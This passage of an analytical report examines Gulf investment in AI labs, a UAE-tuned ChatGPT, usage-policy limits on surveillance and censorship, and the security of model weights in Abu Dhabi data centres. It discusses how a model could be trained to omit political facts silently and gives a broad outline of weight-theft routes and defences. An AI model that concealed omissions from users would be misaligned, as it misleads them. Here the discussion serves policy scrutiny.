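The 10% is a guess, and the release pause could cost much more if it lasted. The decision was also a surprise, because Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. OpenAI said in November that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but that is weaker evidence than a delay a company has already begun.

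Anthropic had warned its investors that its views on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. MGX had the chance to read this warning before it bought more shares.

These decisions are good evidence that shareholders as a group do not control Anthropic's safety policy, but much weaker evidence about Gulf influence in particular. MGX wants roughly what any American pension fund wants from a training delay, and it might even welcome better security for an asset worth billions. A Gulf government's interests differ from those of other shareholders on surveillance, criticism of its rulers, and access to chips and models, so Anthropic could repeatedly delay models for safety reasons and still be reluctant to discuss Emirati prisons.

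### Why the test cannot settle the question

The comparison covers two companies, and several other things changed between the earlier and later statements. Donald Trump returned to office and made selling AI to the Gulf American policy. A lab that became friendlier to the UAE in 2025 might have been responding to Washington, its investors or its own need for data centres. Separating these causes would require a similar lab that faced the same government but took no Gulf money, and no good match exists.

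The table also makes the dates look clearer than they are. A company that hopes to raise money may soften its language before the investor pays, so the "before" statements may already reflect some influence. By July 2025, Anthropic was planning to approach the UAE and Qatar, and OpenAI had courted Abu Dhabi for months before MGX invested.

Silence is harder still to interpret. Suppose the chance that Anthropic would leave the UAE out of its May 2026 paper was 90% if MGX had some influence over what it published, and 70% if MGX had none, because the paper was about China. Someone who had put the probability of influence at 20% before reading the paper should then raise it to

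$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 24\%.$$

Different guesses would give different answers, but the omission changes the estimate only slightly as long as Anthropic had an innocent reason for it. Outspoken statements don't rule out influence either, since a company may criticise authoritarian data centres in general and still avoid criticising the one government that owns its shares. Drafts of the paper would be far better evidence, especially if someone had removed a passage about the UAE and explained why in a margin note.

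## Do government customers change what the models say and what they are used for?

A government that buys AI services can ask for a product that suits it, which a small shareholder such as MGX cannot do. It may want only a chatbot that speaks the local dialect and knows local law, or it may want one that avoids criticising the ruler or helps the police read people's messages. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on such uses, but OpenAI's rules are looser for a government's own chatbot than for the public version of ChatGPT.

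### How a lab adapts a model to a country

The cheapest way to change what a model says is to give it written instructions. OpenAI can put a system message, which users normally don't see, before every conversation, and a customer that builds its own chatbot can add more. The instructions might tell the model to answer in Emirati Arabic or to decline questions about the royal family.

Developers can change the model itself by training a finished model on examples of preferred answers, which adjusts its weights until it gives similar ones. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) describes a collection of such preferences covering 200 aspects of life in Arab countries, from taxi etiquette to stray animals. The preferred answer about alcohol is that it is strictly prohibited for Saudi Arabia, and to drink responsibly in licensed venues for the UAE. The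 same method would work for politics if a developer wrote preferred answers about the monarchy.

A filter is a separate program that checks questions or answers and can block them. *FanarGuard* (2025) presents one for Arabic models. Its list of sensitive topics includes Islamic statehood and governance, the role of religious leaders, and homosexuality. The list defines what the filter covers and does not ban these topics, but an operator could set up a filter that bans them.

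A lab could therefore restrict political content at any of these steps, but some restrictions would be easier for outsiders to notice than others. When a filter blocks an answer, the software has a record of the block and can notify the user. Instructions exist as text, which someone might leak or coax out of the model. Further training is the hardest to detect, because a model trained to describe a mass trial of dissidents as an ordinary security case will give that description, and nothing in the system will flag an omission.

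### The UAE version of ChatGPT

Albergotti (2026) reported on 6 February in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the two companies were building a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials said it was for the UAE government. They planned to train an existing model further because training a new one would cost too much.

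The details were still unsettled, and the final version might include content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said anonymously that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This account does not show that OpenAI agreed to this.

Residents can still use the global ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to restrict answers where Emirati law prohibits the content, and to inform the user when it does. Albergotti gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks about gay rights and is told that the request violates local law.

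A chatbot's opportunities to mislead the public depend on how the government uses it. One that helps civil servants draft letters has few, but it would have many more if a ministry put it on a website for residents or if schools adopted it. G42's subsidiary Inception42 agreed in November 2026 to bring OpenAI's models to schools as well as government offices, though not necessarily this version.

### What OpenAI says localisation may not change

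On the day of the Semafor report, OpenAI published its rules on localisation, or adapting a product to a country, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The document does not mention the UAE. Its example is a pilot in Estonia that adapts ChatGPT to the school curriculum. In consumer products, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, OpenAI will tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. It will also identify anything it adds.

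These are strong promises, because a reader in Dubai would at least know that something was missing. But they leave a lot of room for local law. The underlying rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public document on how its models should behave, and they exempt "legal compliance" from the limits on localisation. This exception probably matters little in Estonia, but it could cover much of what a critic would want to ask in the UAE, where the US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* found serious restrictions on free expression.

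The promises also apply only to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. The Model Spec encourages developers, and organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. A ministry with its own chatbot would normally belong to one of these groups. Developers can also override the default of objectivity. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. A ministry could presumably likewise tell its chatbot to answer from the government's point of view.

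OpenAI points out that users can always turn to consumer ChatGPT for a transparent answer. That helps a resident who already suspects something is missing, but is less useful to a pupil who trusts the school's assistant.

Some limits apply to every customer. OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes". A chatbot that lied about a political trial might well break these rules, but it is less clear whether one that changed the subject would.

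Consumer ChatGPT and a government version could handle questions about Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights defender, differently. Security forces arrested him in 2017, and he received a ten-year sentence the following year on charges related to his activism, according to MENA Rights Group's *Human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor facing new terrorism charges in "UAE84" trial*. In the Model Spec's closest example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square. A good answer describes the 1989 massacre and China's censorship of it, while a bad one declines to answer or describes the square as a landmark. By that standard, consumer ChatGPT should either describe Mansoor's case or tell the user that Emirati law prevents it. A government version could omit the case without telling anyone.

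Even in consumer ChatGPT, the rule behind the Tiananmen example, "No topic is off limits", is only a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the Model Spec. OpenAI's limits on localisation protect only rules above that level. Under the objectivity rule, which ranks higher, the model should resist outside customisation that introduces biases or omissions into ChatGPT, so the two rules partly overlap.

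OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a pledge never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach a model to break the rules. Only tests can therefore show what a localised model does, since the published rules are evidence of OpenAI's intentions.

### Tests of answers on Gulf politics

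Nobody appears to have published an independent test of how ChatGPT or Claude answers questions about Gulf politics. One of the closest studies, *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), tests whether models' answers are culturally appropriate for Arabic speakers, using prompts in eight categories of cultural sensitivity. Cultural appropriateness is different from political candour, since a model could score well by avoiding offence while giving no useful information about a political prisoner.

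A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could put the same questions, in Arabic and English, to ChatGPT inside and outside the UAE and to the government version, then count refusals, omissions and notices. Suppose the ordinary version refused 5% of the questions and the local version 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

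$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{(0.15-0.05)^2} \approx 137$$

questions for each version. Access would be the main difficulty. Anyone in the UAE can question the consumer version, but testing a chatbot for officials would probably require the government's permission. The version that OpenAI's promises cover least is therefore also the hardest to check.

### The UAE's record and the labs' usage policies

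Emirati authorities have long monitored their critics. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2017) reported that the government had used expensive surveillance software to target a leading activist. In 2025 a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents after a mass trial, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates*. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025* describes enforced disappearances of political opponents.

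Ordinary residents are at risk too. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* report on internet freedom describes surveillance, arrests and harassment of people for peaceful online activity. The country's total score is 28 out of 100.

Language models could make this kind of monitoring much cheaper. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), an agency could have a model read a million 100-token messages a day for $100. A state that once saved its expensive spyware for prominent activists could afford to have a model read messages from almost everyone whose communications it already collected.

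Both labs' written policies prohibit most of this. The table compares the UAE's record with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI's separate principles for national security work, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

| Practice | The UAE's record | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring critics | Spyware against an activist; surveillance of ordinary users | No mass domestic surveillance; police and intelligence uses need approval | No tracking of people's communications or online activity without consent |
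| Prosecuting speech | Long prison sentences for online content | No retaliation for "the lawful exercise of rights" | No advice on whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute |
| Censorship | Serious restrictions on speech and the media | No interference with people's exercise of human rights | No identifying content for a government to censor |
| Propaganda | Pro-government disinformation on social media | No manipulation or deception | No concealing who sponsors messages meant to sway opinion |

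Anthropic's bans are more specific, and most of them do not depend on local law. OpenAI's ban on retaliation protects only the "lawful" exercise of rights. If Emirati law makes a critical post a crime, officials could argue that they are punishing an offence. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected similarly to OpenAI's contract with the US military, which banned domestic surveillance "consistent with applicable laws", arguing that the American government reads those laws loosely. Americans can at least challenge that reading in independent courts, whereas judicial authority in the UAE ultimately rests with the hereditary rulers. OpenAI's principles do rule out support for gross violations of human rights, whatever local law permits.

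OpenAI may approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, case by case. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and its policy does not limit this to democracies. Anthropic has described an exception for foreign intelligence analysis that left its bans on censorship and domestic surveillance in place.

OpenAI's July 2026 principles recognise that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". OpenAI says an alliance with the United States can count in such a country's favour but should not be decisive. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) names Britain, Japan, Poland and several other partners, but no Gulf state. OpenAI's known customers in the UAE are civilian bodies and companies, but their separation from the security services is limited, because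 the country's national security adviser chairs G42.

### What a lab can see when its model runs abroad

If a government uses a lab's own service, its requests pass through the lab's software wherever the chips are. The lab can scan those requests for signs of abuse and suspend the account. OpenAI can therefore probably monitor Abu Dhabi's permit project, which uses OpenAI's local inference service, unless the contract prevents this. OpenAI also lets business customers keep their data in the UAE, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI has announced a new feature for UAE business users*. The storage location does not determine who may read the data.

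Labs can lose track of a customer when another company resells the model. TechRadar reports that, according to OpenAI employees, the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud while OpenAI's own policy banned military use. Microsoft's service had different rules. Inception42 could play a similar role in the UAE. Since November 2026, companies have needed OpenAI's approval to give others direct access to its models, so OpenAI could make access to their records a condition of approval.

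OpenAI accepts that its visibility into highly sensitive government work "may appropriately be limited". It wants government oversight officials to be able to monitor high-risk uses, with extra tools such as audit logs where necessary. In a democracy, those officials may be independent of the agency they check, but in the UAE both would ultimately answer to the same rulers.

Even complete records would leave out a lot. A request to summarise one person's posts about prison conditions could come from a journalist, a charity or an intelligence officer. If the officer then copies the summary into an arrest file, the lab sees only the summary. An agency could also use an American model for the harmless parts of a task and do the rest on an open model, which it can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used.

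### Is it better to sell under rules than to stay away?

The case for selling to Emirati ministries is that they might otherwise use Chinese models, and nobody in the United States could then suspend their accounts. Open models are a realistic alternative. Fortune (2025) reported that Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, suggested countries could use them for some purposes, such as government services, when other options cost too much.

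The argument is convincing for consumer ChatGPT, because residents would lose a source of information if it left. It is weaker for security work, because an agency with access to an open model without rules will use it for anything an American model's rules forbid, whether or not OpenAI is in the country. The argument also does not justify a version of ChatGPT that follows the monarchy's political line, since OpenAI could offer only the ordinary version. Abu Dhabi might then build its own chatbot, but OpenAI would not have helped to write the official answers.

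Critics can argue that OpenAI will be lenient with Abu Dhabi because Abu Dhabi companies distribute OpenAI's models and build its data centre, and Abu Dhabi funds may invest in OpenAI again. OpenAI also decides for itself which exceptions to allow.

The best public evidence that a lab will enforce its rules against a government comes from Anthropic's dealings with the United States. Gizmodo, citing Semafor, reports that Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also partly about domestic surveillance, but in that case the Pentagon openly asked for permission. Catching a customer that breaks the rules without asking is harder, and no public record shows Anthropic or OpenAI suspending a Gulf government customer. No one has published evidence that Emirati agencies have used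 either company's models against critics. This could be because the customers follow the rules or because the labs don't check.

OpenAI could make the difference easier to see by publishing the exceptions it grants. It compares its principles for security work to common law, in which individual decisions build up "case law". Courts generally publish their decisions, but OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company and to announce changes to the principles. If it approved a request from an Emirati agency without changing the principles, the public might never find out.

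## Can chips and models be kept secure in Gulf data centres?

A lab can suspend a government's account if it catches the government misusing its model, but it can't cut off someone who has copied the model or stolen the chips. A data centre in the Gulf exposes both the model and the chips to the host state and, as Iran showed in 2026, to that state's enemies.

### Four threats

The simplest threat is diversion, the transfer of chips to a country barred from buying them. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips largely to slow China's progress, and a chip that reaches China through Abu Dhabi undermines that goal as much as one sold to China directly. The harm depends on how many chips are diverted, since a few dozen would help a university laboratory but training a frontier model takes many thousands.

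Remote use does similar harm without any chips leaving the data centre. A barred company can rent computing over the internet, perhaps through a front company in a third country, and train its own model on machines in Abu Dhabi. Renting 5% of Stargate UAE's first phase would give it about 5,000 chips, and a physical inspection would not detect this because every chip would still be in place. To catch such a customer, the operator has to know who is ultimately paying and what they are running.

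Theft of model weights harms the lab most directly. RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief gets a trained model without paying for the training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove the lab's restrictions, and the lab cannot see how the copy is used or switch it off.

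The last threat is losing the site itself, to an enemy attack or to the host. If a missile destroys a data centre, the lab still has copies of its model elsewhere, but it loses the capacity and its customers lose the service. If the host seizes the building, it gets the chips and possibly the model. A host can also gain a lot just by threatening to cut the power.

A defence against one of these threats may not help against another. For example, guards who can stop people from removing chips can't stop them from renting those chips, and encryption protects weights against theft but not against a missile strike.

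### OpenAI's security paper

On 17 May 2025, two days after the American and Emirati governments unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, OpenAI published a short paper, *Our Approach to Security*, as an update to its OpenAI for Countries announcement. OpenAI sets out three principles in it: to maintain its technological lead, to build an international coalition for American-built "democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

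These principles are about strategy more than security. Keeping the best infrastructure at home also improves security, because the lab then has less to lose abroad. But OpenAI sets no limit on how much of its computing may go to other countries, and a principle about the "most advanced" sites does not restrict the total.

The paper also describes three safeguards. The first, which OpenAI calls "multilayered model security", is mainly a defence against weight theft. It includes encryption, security features built into the hardware, and a "zero-trust" design, which checks every user and device, even those already inside the network. OpenAI says these protections will become stronger as its models become more capable. It also promises to invest in physical security and in protecting its supply chain, which could help against break-ins and diversion.

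"Strict personnel oversight" addresses theft by insiders. The paper's firmest promise is that no person or organisation will get access to OpenAI's information systems, intellectual property or models without OpenAI's direct approval, and that OpenAI will monitor those who do. However, an electrician or guard employed by the landlord can stand next to the machines without access to OpenAI's systems.

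OpenAI will conduct "pre-deployment reviews" to assess the risks before it deploys each new model. It accepts that some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on hazardous capabilities. This could be the most effective safeguard against both theft and seizure, because a model that OpenAI never sends to Abu Dhabi can't be taken there. Withholding a model would also leave a partner country with a weaker product than it may have expected when it helped pay for a data centre.

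OpenAI promises much less on diversion and remote use. It says it is working with American officials, including those who oversee export controls, but it does not offer to count chips or check other tenants' customers. This may be reasonable for a company that probably won't own the chips, but it leaves the data centre's owner and the American government to deal with both threats.

The paper does not name a security standard that OpenAI will meet or an outside auditor who will check. It links to a more specific post from a year earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which proposes encrypting weights so that only authorised chips can read them. Under this proposal, data centre technicians and cloud engineers could not access the weights without authorisation, and visitors could not bring storage devices in or out. OpenAI also wanted research into remote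 "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data.

A kill switch could help if a host seized a site, provided the command arrived before somebody cut the connection. But in 2024 OpenAI listed kill switches only as an area for research. It also acknowledged that the encryption technology for AI chips was new, and that similar technology for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities.

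Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for democratic AI* argues that it is a problem for another country's "sovereign" AI project to need US government approval, and that the security paper confirms that OpenAI and Washington would be in charge. The objection is fair, but any power OpenAI gives a host to make the project more sovereign, such as choosing the staff or controlling the network, is one the host could also use to reach the weights.

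### When a model runs inside the UAE

Until 2026, a ministry in Abu Dhabi that used ChatGPT sent its requests to servers abroad, where the weights stayed. In August 2026, OpenAI began to offer local inference ("inference residency") in the UAE to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu subscribers. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that only the United States and Europe already had the service. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi government's permit project also uses local inference.

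A chip cannot run a model without its weights, so local inference means that OpenAI has put working copies of some models in the UAE. Storing customers' files there already meant that a thief could harm a ministry by stealing its files. Local inference changes the risk more, because someone who stole the weights would have a model that can do work for anyone.

OpenAI has limited which models it sends to the UAE. The service began with only GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, it now runs GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither is among OpenAI's most capable models in late 2026. OpenAI does not say whether it chose older models for security reasons, and a shortage of local chips could also explain the choice. Either way, a thief in the UAE would get a model behind the frontier. That protection will weaken if customers persuade OpenAI to send newer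 models, which they have good reason to want.

Much of the system remains outside the UAE. OpenAI guarantees only that the AI chips processing a customer's content are in the country. Logins, request routing and some other processing may take place elsewhere. In a dispute, OpenAI could therefore probably stop the service from abroad by refusing logins or no longer routing requests to the local machines, but that would not delete the weights already on those machines.

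Running finished models also exposes less than training new ones would. Researchers training a model need to discuss methods, read code and compare failed experiments. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A site that only runs finished models needs few people who have it. If OpenAI moved training to Abu Dhabi, it would have to protect its researchers' knowledge there as well as its model weights.

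### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including officials, security specialists and staff at AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Good general security, with few copies of the weights |
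| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guarded or locked sites and two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Weights encrypted while in use, four layers, and vetting of investors |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving customers, and eight layers |

Protecting against a state therefore requires at least level 4, or level 5 if the state makes the theft a top priority. In 2024, RAND wrote that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

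One measure at level 4 is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in less than half an hour. But the text that users receive is tiny by comparison. If each of a rack's 72 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, the rack would need to send out only 288 kilobytes a second. With a limit of 300 kilobytes a second, copying the model from that rack would take

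$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{3 \times 10^{5}\text{ bytes per second}} \approx 6.7\text{ million seconds} \approx 77\text{ days},$$

which gives the lab time to notice. The speeds here are invented, and images and large files would need more room. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hinder legitimate use.

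An attacker's chances of getting through each layer of security can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. In that case, an attacker with a 50% chance at each layer would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. A foreign spy service has to defeat the guards, locks, staff checks and network one after another, but a host government may have legal power over the guards, building, power supply and many of the staff at the same time, so several layers could fail together.

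RAND similarly notes that most of its analysis assumes a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret, and that organisations based in countries whose intelligence services have used state power on their own soil "will have a significantly harder time" than the analysis implies. This warning is about where an organisation is based, but it applies equally to a data centre an American company uses in Abu Dhabi. Researchers have linked Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs the company building Stargate UAE, to hacking and surveillance operations.

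Level 4 also requires a lab to vet its investors. RAND lists organisational leverage among the ways to gain access to model weights, along with bribes, extortion and getting a spy hired. MGX, a passive shareholder, has no known access to weights at either lab. At OpenAI, however, MGX and the data centre's landlord have the same chairman, so vetting them separately would miss part of the risk.

### How secure are the labs now?

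The labs do not publish their RAND levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3, which is good enough against criminals but not against states. It mentions a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but the group got in through a supplier, and a data centre abroad adds more suppliers.

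*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older talk by a former member of Anthropic's security staff, placed most labs at security level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 might take five years of research and development. If both estimates are right, the labs have improved but are still two levels short of what RAND recommends for defending against a determined major power.

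EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company put off training a new base model to strengthen its defences against weight theft. This may be part of the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, which was partly to improve weight security. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to safety projects. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

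The delay means that a leading lab, with no announced data centre in the Gulf, considered its security too weak for its next model. It is not evidence of a theft, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. A lab with that concern would find it hard to justify putting the same model in a building owned by a foreign security chief's company.

The most detailed plan for reaching level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The task force aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion, several years, and a state's existing spy network. In response, it proposes a network with no outside connections, windowless rooms shielded against radio signals, and a rule that nobody works alone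 near the machines.

Two parts of the draft are bad news for Stargate UAE. Thiergart and colleagues warn that builders must plan such features years in advance. The first buildings in Abu Dhabi are nearly finished, and the partners have not said whether the buildings include them. Thiergart and colleagues also note that chip makers' security designs do not cover physical attacks, and they discuss Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes Stargate UAE's GB300 chips. Encryption on these chips could stop a hacker who has taken over the server's software, but the manufacturers' designs do not cover a host with plenty of time to attack the chip in its own laboratory.

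No public AI service could meet this draft standard anywhere, because a network without outside connections cannot answer customers' questions. ChatGPT's servers in Texas would fail it too. The design suits models that a lab uses only for its own research. Abu Dhabi should instead be judged on how much risk the location adds, mainly through the host's legal power over the site and its ability to reach the machines.

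METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42's safety framework alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other companies, and identifies protecting model weights as one of the elements these policies share. Such a policy can make G42's staff more careful, but it does not bind the Emirati security services.

### The case for building in the Gulf, and the case against

The Trump administration strongly supports the projects. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, said it was "very important" to work with Middle Eastern countries on technology, according to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*.

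Supporters say that diversion would be easy to detect because the equipment is so large. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips is taller than most people and weighs more than a tonne. The first phase of Stargate UAE has room for about 1,430 such racks, so an inspector who spent one minute on each could count them all in 24 hours. Inspectors would also need to check serial numbers, because someone could remove servers and leave the rack standing, but a small team could do this in a few weeks. This argument is convincing for large-scale smuggling from a known site, as long as inspectors can visit when they choose.

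Counting the chips in a data centre does not show who is using them remotely. Supporters of the deals rely on the American companies that will operate the data centres to turn away barred customers. Oracle and Microsoft have good reason to do so, because they have large businesses that depend on Washington's goodwill. But it is still unclear what "operate" means at Stargate UAE. G42 was also reportedly due to receive about a fifth of the chips sent to the UAE each year, and an American company running the rest may know nothing about G42's customers.

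Supporters also argue that if the United States refused to sell, the Gulf would buy from Huawei. The danger is real, since G42 used Huawei equipment until it agreed to cut its ties with China. Its size depends on whether Huawei can make enough advanced chips to export after supplying China. If it can, then by refusing to sell, the United States would lose both the sale and its influence over how the Gulf uses the chips.

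But the Huawei argument supports selling chips more than sending weights. If Abu Dhabi filled a data centre with Huawei's chips, OpenAI's weights would not be on them. OpenAI could also sell to Emirati customers from servers elsewhere, as it did before August 2026. Some customers would object to sending their data abroad, and a few might choose a Chinese model they could run locally. Losing those customers would harm OpenAI less than the theft of a frontier model would.

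Critics worry that the host would have leverage over a lab even if nothing were stolen. Once the lab's customers depend on computing in Abu Dhabi, the government can delay staff visas, hold up the next building or raise the price of power without breaking any agreement with Washington. The UAE also has a lot to lose, because its chips come from the United States and it wants more of them every year. This makes seizure unlikely while relations are good, but it protects the lab less if they break down, because a government that no longer expects more chips has a stronger reason to keep those it has.

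The risk from insiders is harder to assess. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk at any company, including in the United States. In the Gulf, many of the people who maintain a site are likely to be foreign workers whose right to stay depends on the host government, so they may struggle to refuse an official's request. OpenAI can reduce the danger by limiting how many people on site can do anything useful with the machines, as its encryption proposals aim to do. Its rule about approving staff would help less, because an honest technician can pass every background check and come under pressure later.

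Concentrating computing abroad is a longer-term concern. At its full gigawatt, Stargate UAE would be about as large as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and the whole campus would be five times that size. The more of the world's AI computing the Gulf has, the more any dispute or disaster there would harm the labs. OpenAI's principle of keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America partly addresses this, but critics could fairly ask for a numerical limit, such as the largest share of its computing that OpenAI would place in any one foreign country.

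### The 2026 war

Before 2026, the public debate centred on theft and diversion. American officials feared that G42 would pass technology to China, and Microsoft's contract with G42 was largely meant to prevent that. RAND listed armed break-ins and military takeovers as ways to steal weights, but did not cover how to keep a service running. OpenAI's security paper mentions physical security but not war. The Gulf states had long presented themselves as safe places to do business, and few people expected the first serious damage to come from the air.

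In February 2026, war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times. In September, Amazon's website still listed its cloud services in the region as disrupted.

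These were ordinary commercial data centres owned by Amazon, one of the world's most experienced cloud companies and Anthropic's largest outside shareholder. Customers there lost reliable service for about six months, though nobody stole a chip or copied a model. Better encryption, staff checks or rack counts would not have helped.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target, with a map of the supposed site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had targeted it during the war. There are no reports that Iran hit Stargate UAE itself.

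An alliance with Washington can both protect and endanger a data centre. The UAE can buy the chips only because of its American alliance, and American forces nearby might help defend them. But Iran attacked Gulf states because they host those forces, and it would have had less reason to threaten a data centre in a country with no American bases.

The war is the best available evidence on physical risk, because the damage to Amazon's sites is known and the threat to Stargate UAE was public. It provides little evidence on the risk of seizure by the Emirati government, which wanted to protect the data centres as much as their American users did and kept building through the war. Critics who had warned about that government were right that the location was dangerous, but so far the danger has come from the UAE's enemy.

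### The redesign

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the attacks started. On 11 September 2026, Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that the UAE was revising the whole five-gigawatt project. Four of them said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single campus. According to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), the reasoning is that a single campus would be too easy to hit.

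The officials were also considering putting some buildings underground and housing the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert but has mountains in the northern and eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Other measures include missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems.

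Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect the project's cost and schedule. G42 neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying the project's details were "subject to continuous review". Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that such changes were "vitally necessary" and called the war an "economic earthquake" for the Gulf.

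Spreading out the sites would not necessarily reduce the expected damage. Suppose that any site has a 10% chance of being knocked out in a war. A single campus then has a 10% chance of losing everything. With ten smaller sites, the chance of losing at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%,$$

but each loss removes only a tenth of the capacity. The average loss is 10% in both cases. What changes is that a total loss becomes extremely unlikely, at least if the sites' fates are independent. A large coordinated attack would make them less so. Smaller sites may also be less tempting targets, which would lower the average too.

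The new plan could make theft and diversion harder to prevent. Ten sites need ten sets of guards, vetted staff and inspections, and inspectors may find a bunker harder to get into than a campus outside Abu Dhabi. RAND advises labs to keep model weights on a few closely watched systems, but a network of data centres running the same model needs a copy at each. A lab could limit the problem by sending weights to only one or two sites, but those sites would then be the most valuable targets for attackers.

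Mixing military and civilian work would add another danger. If the Emirati armed forces use part of the network, an enemy has a stronger reason to attack it and a better argument that it is a legitimate target. Keeping military data in separate buildings would help if the enemy could identify those buildings and was willing to spare the civilian ones.

The redesign will do little to protect OpenAI's first 200 megawatts. Two of Reuters' sources expected that phase to go ahead at the existing site, with some added protection against aerial attack. OpenAI will therefore start at the site Iran marked on its map, and any move to safer sites will come in later phases.

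Until then, local customers have less protection than they would with a normal cloud service. If a data centre in Frankfurt fails, a cloud company can usually move the work to another country. A ministry that pays for processing inside the UAE has asked OpenAI not to move its work abroad, and OpenAI also keeps the backups of these customers' files in the country. The ministry could let its data go abroad in an emergency, but it would have to make that decision during a missile attack, and OpenAI would need to have spare capacity elsewhere at that moment.

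## What can the US government do to these deals?

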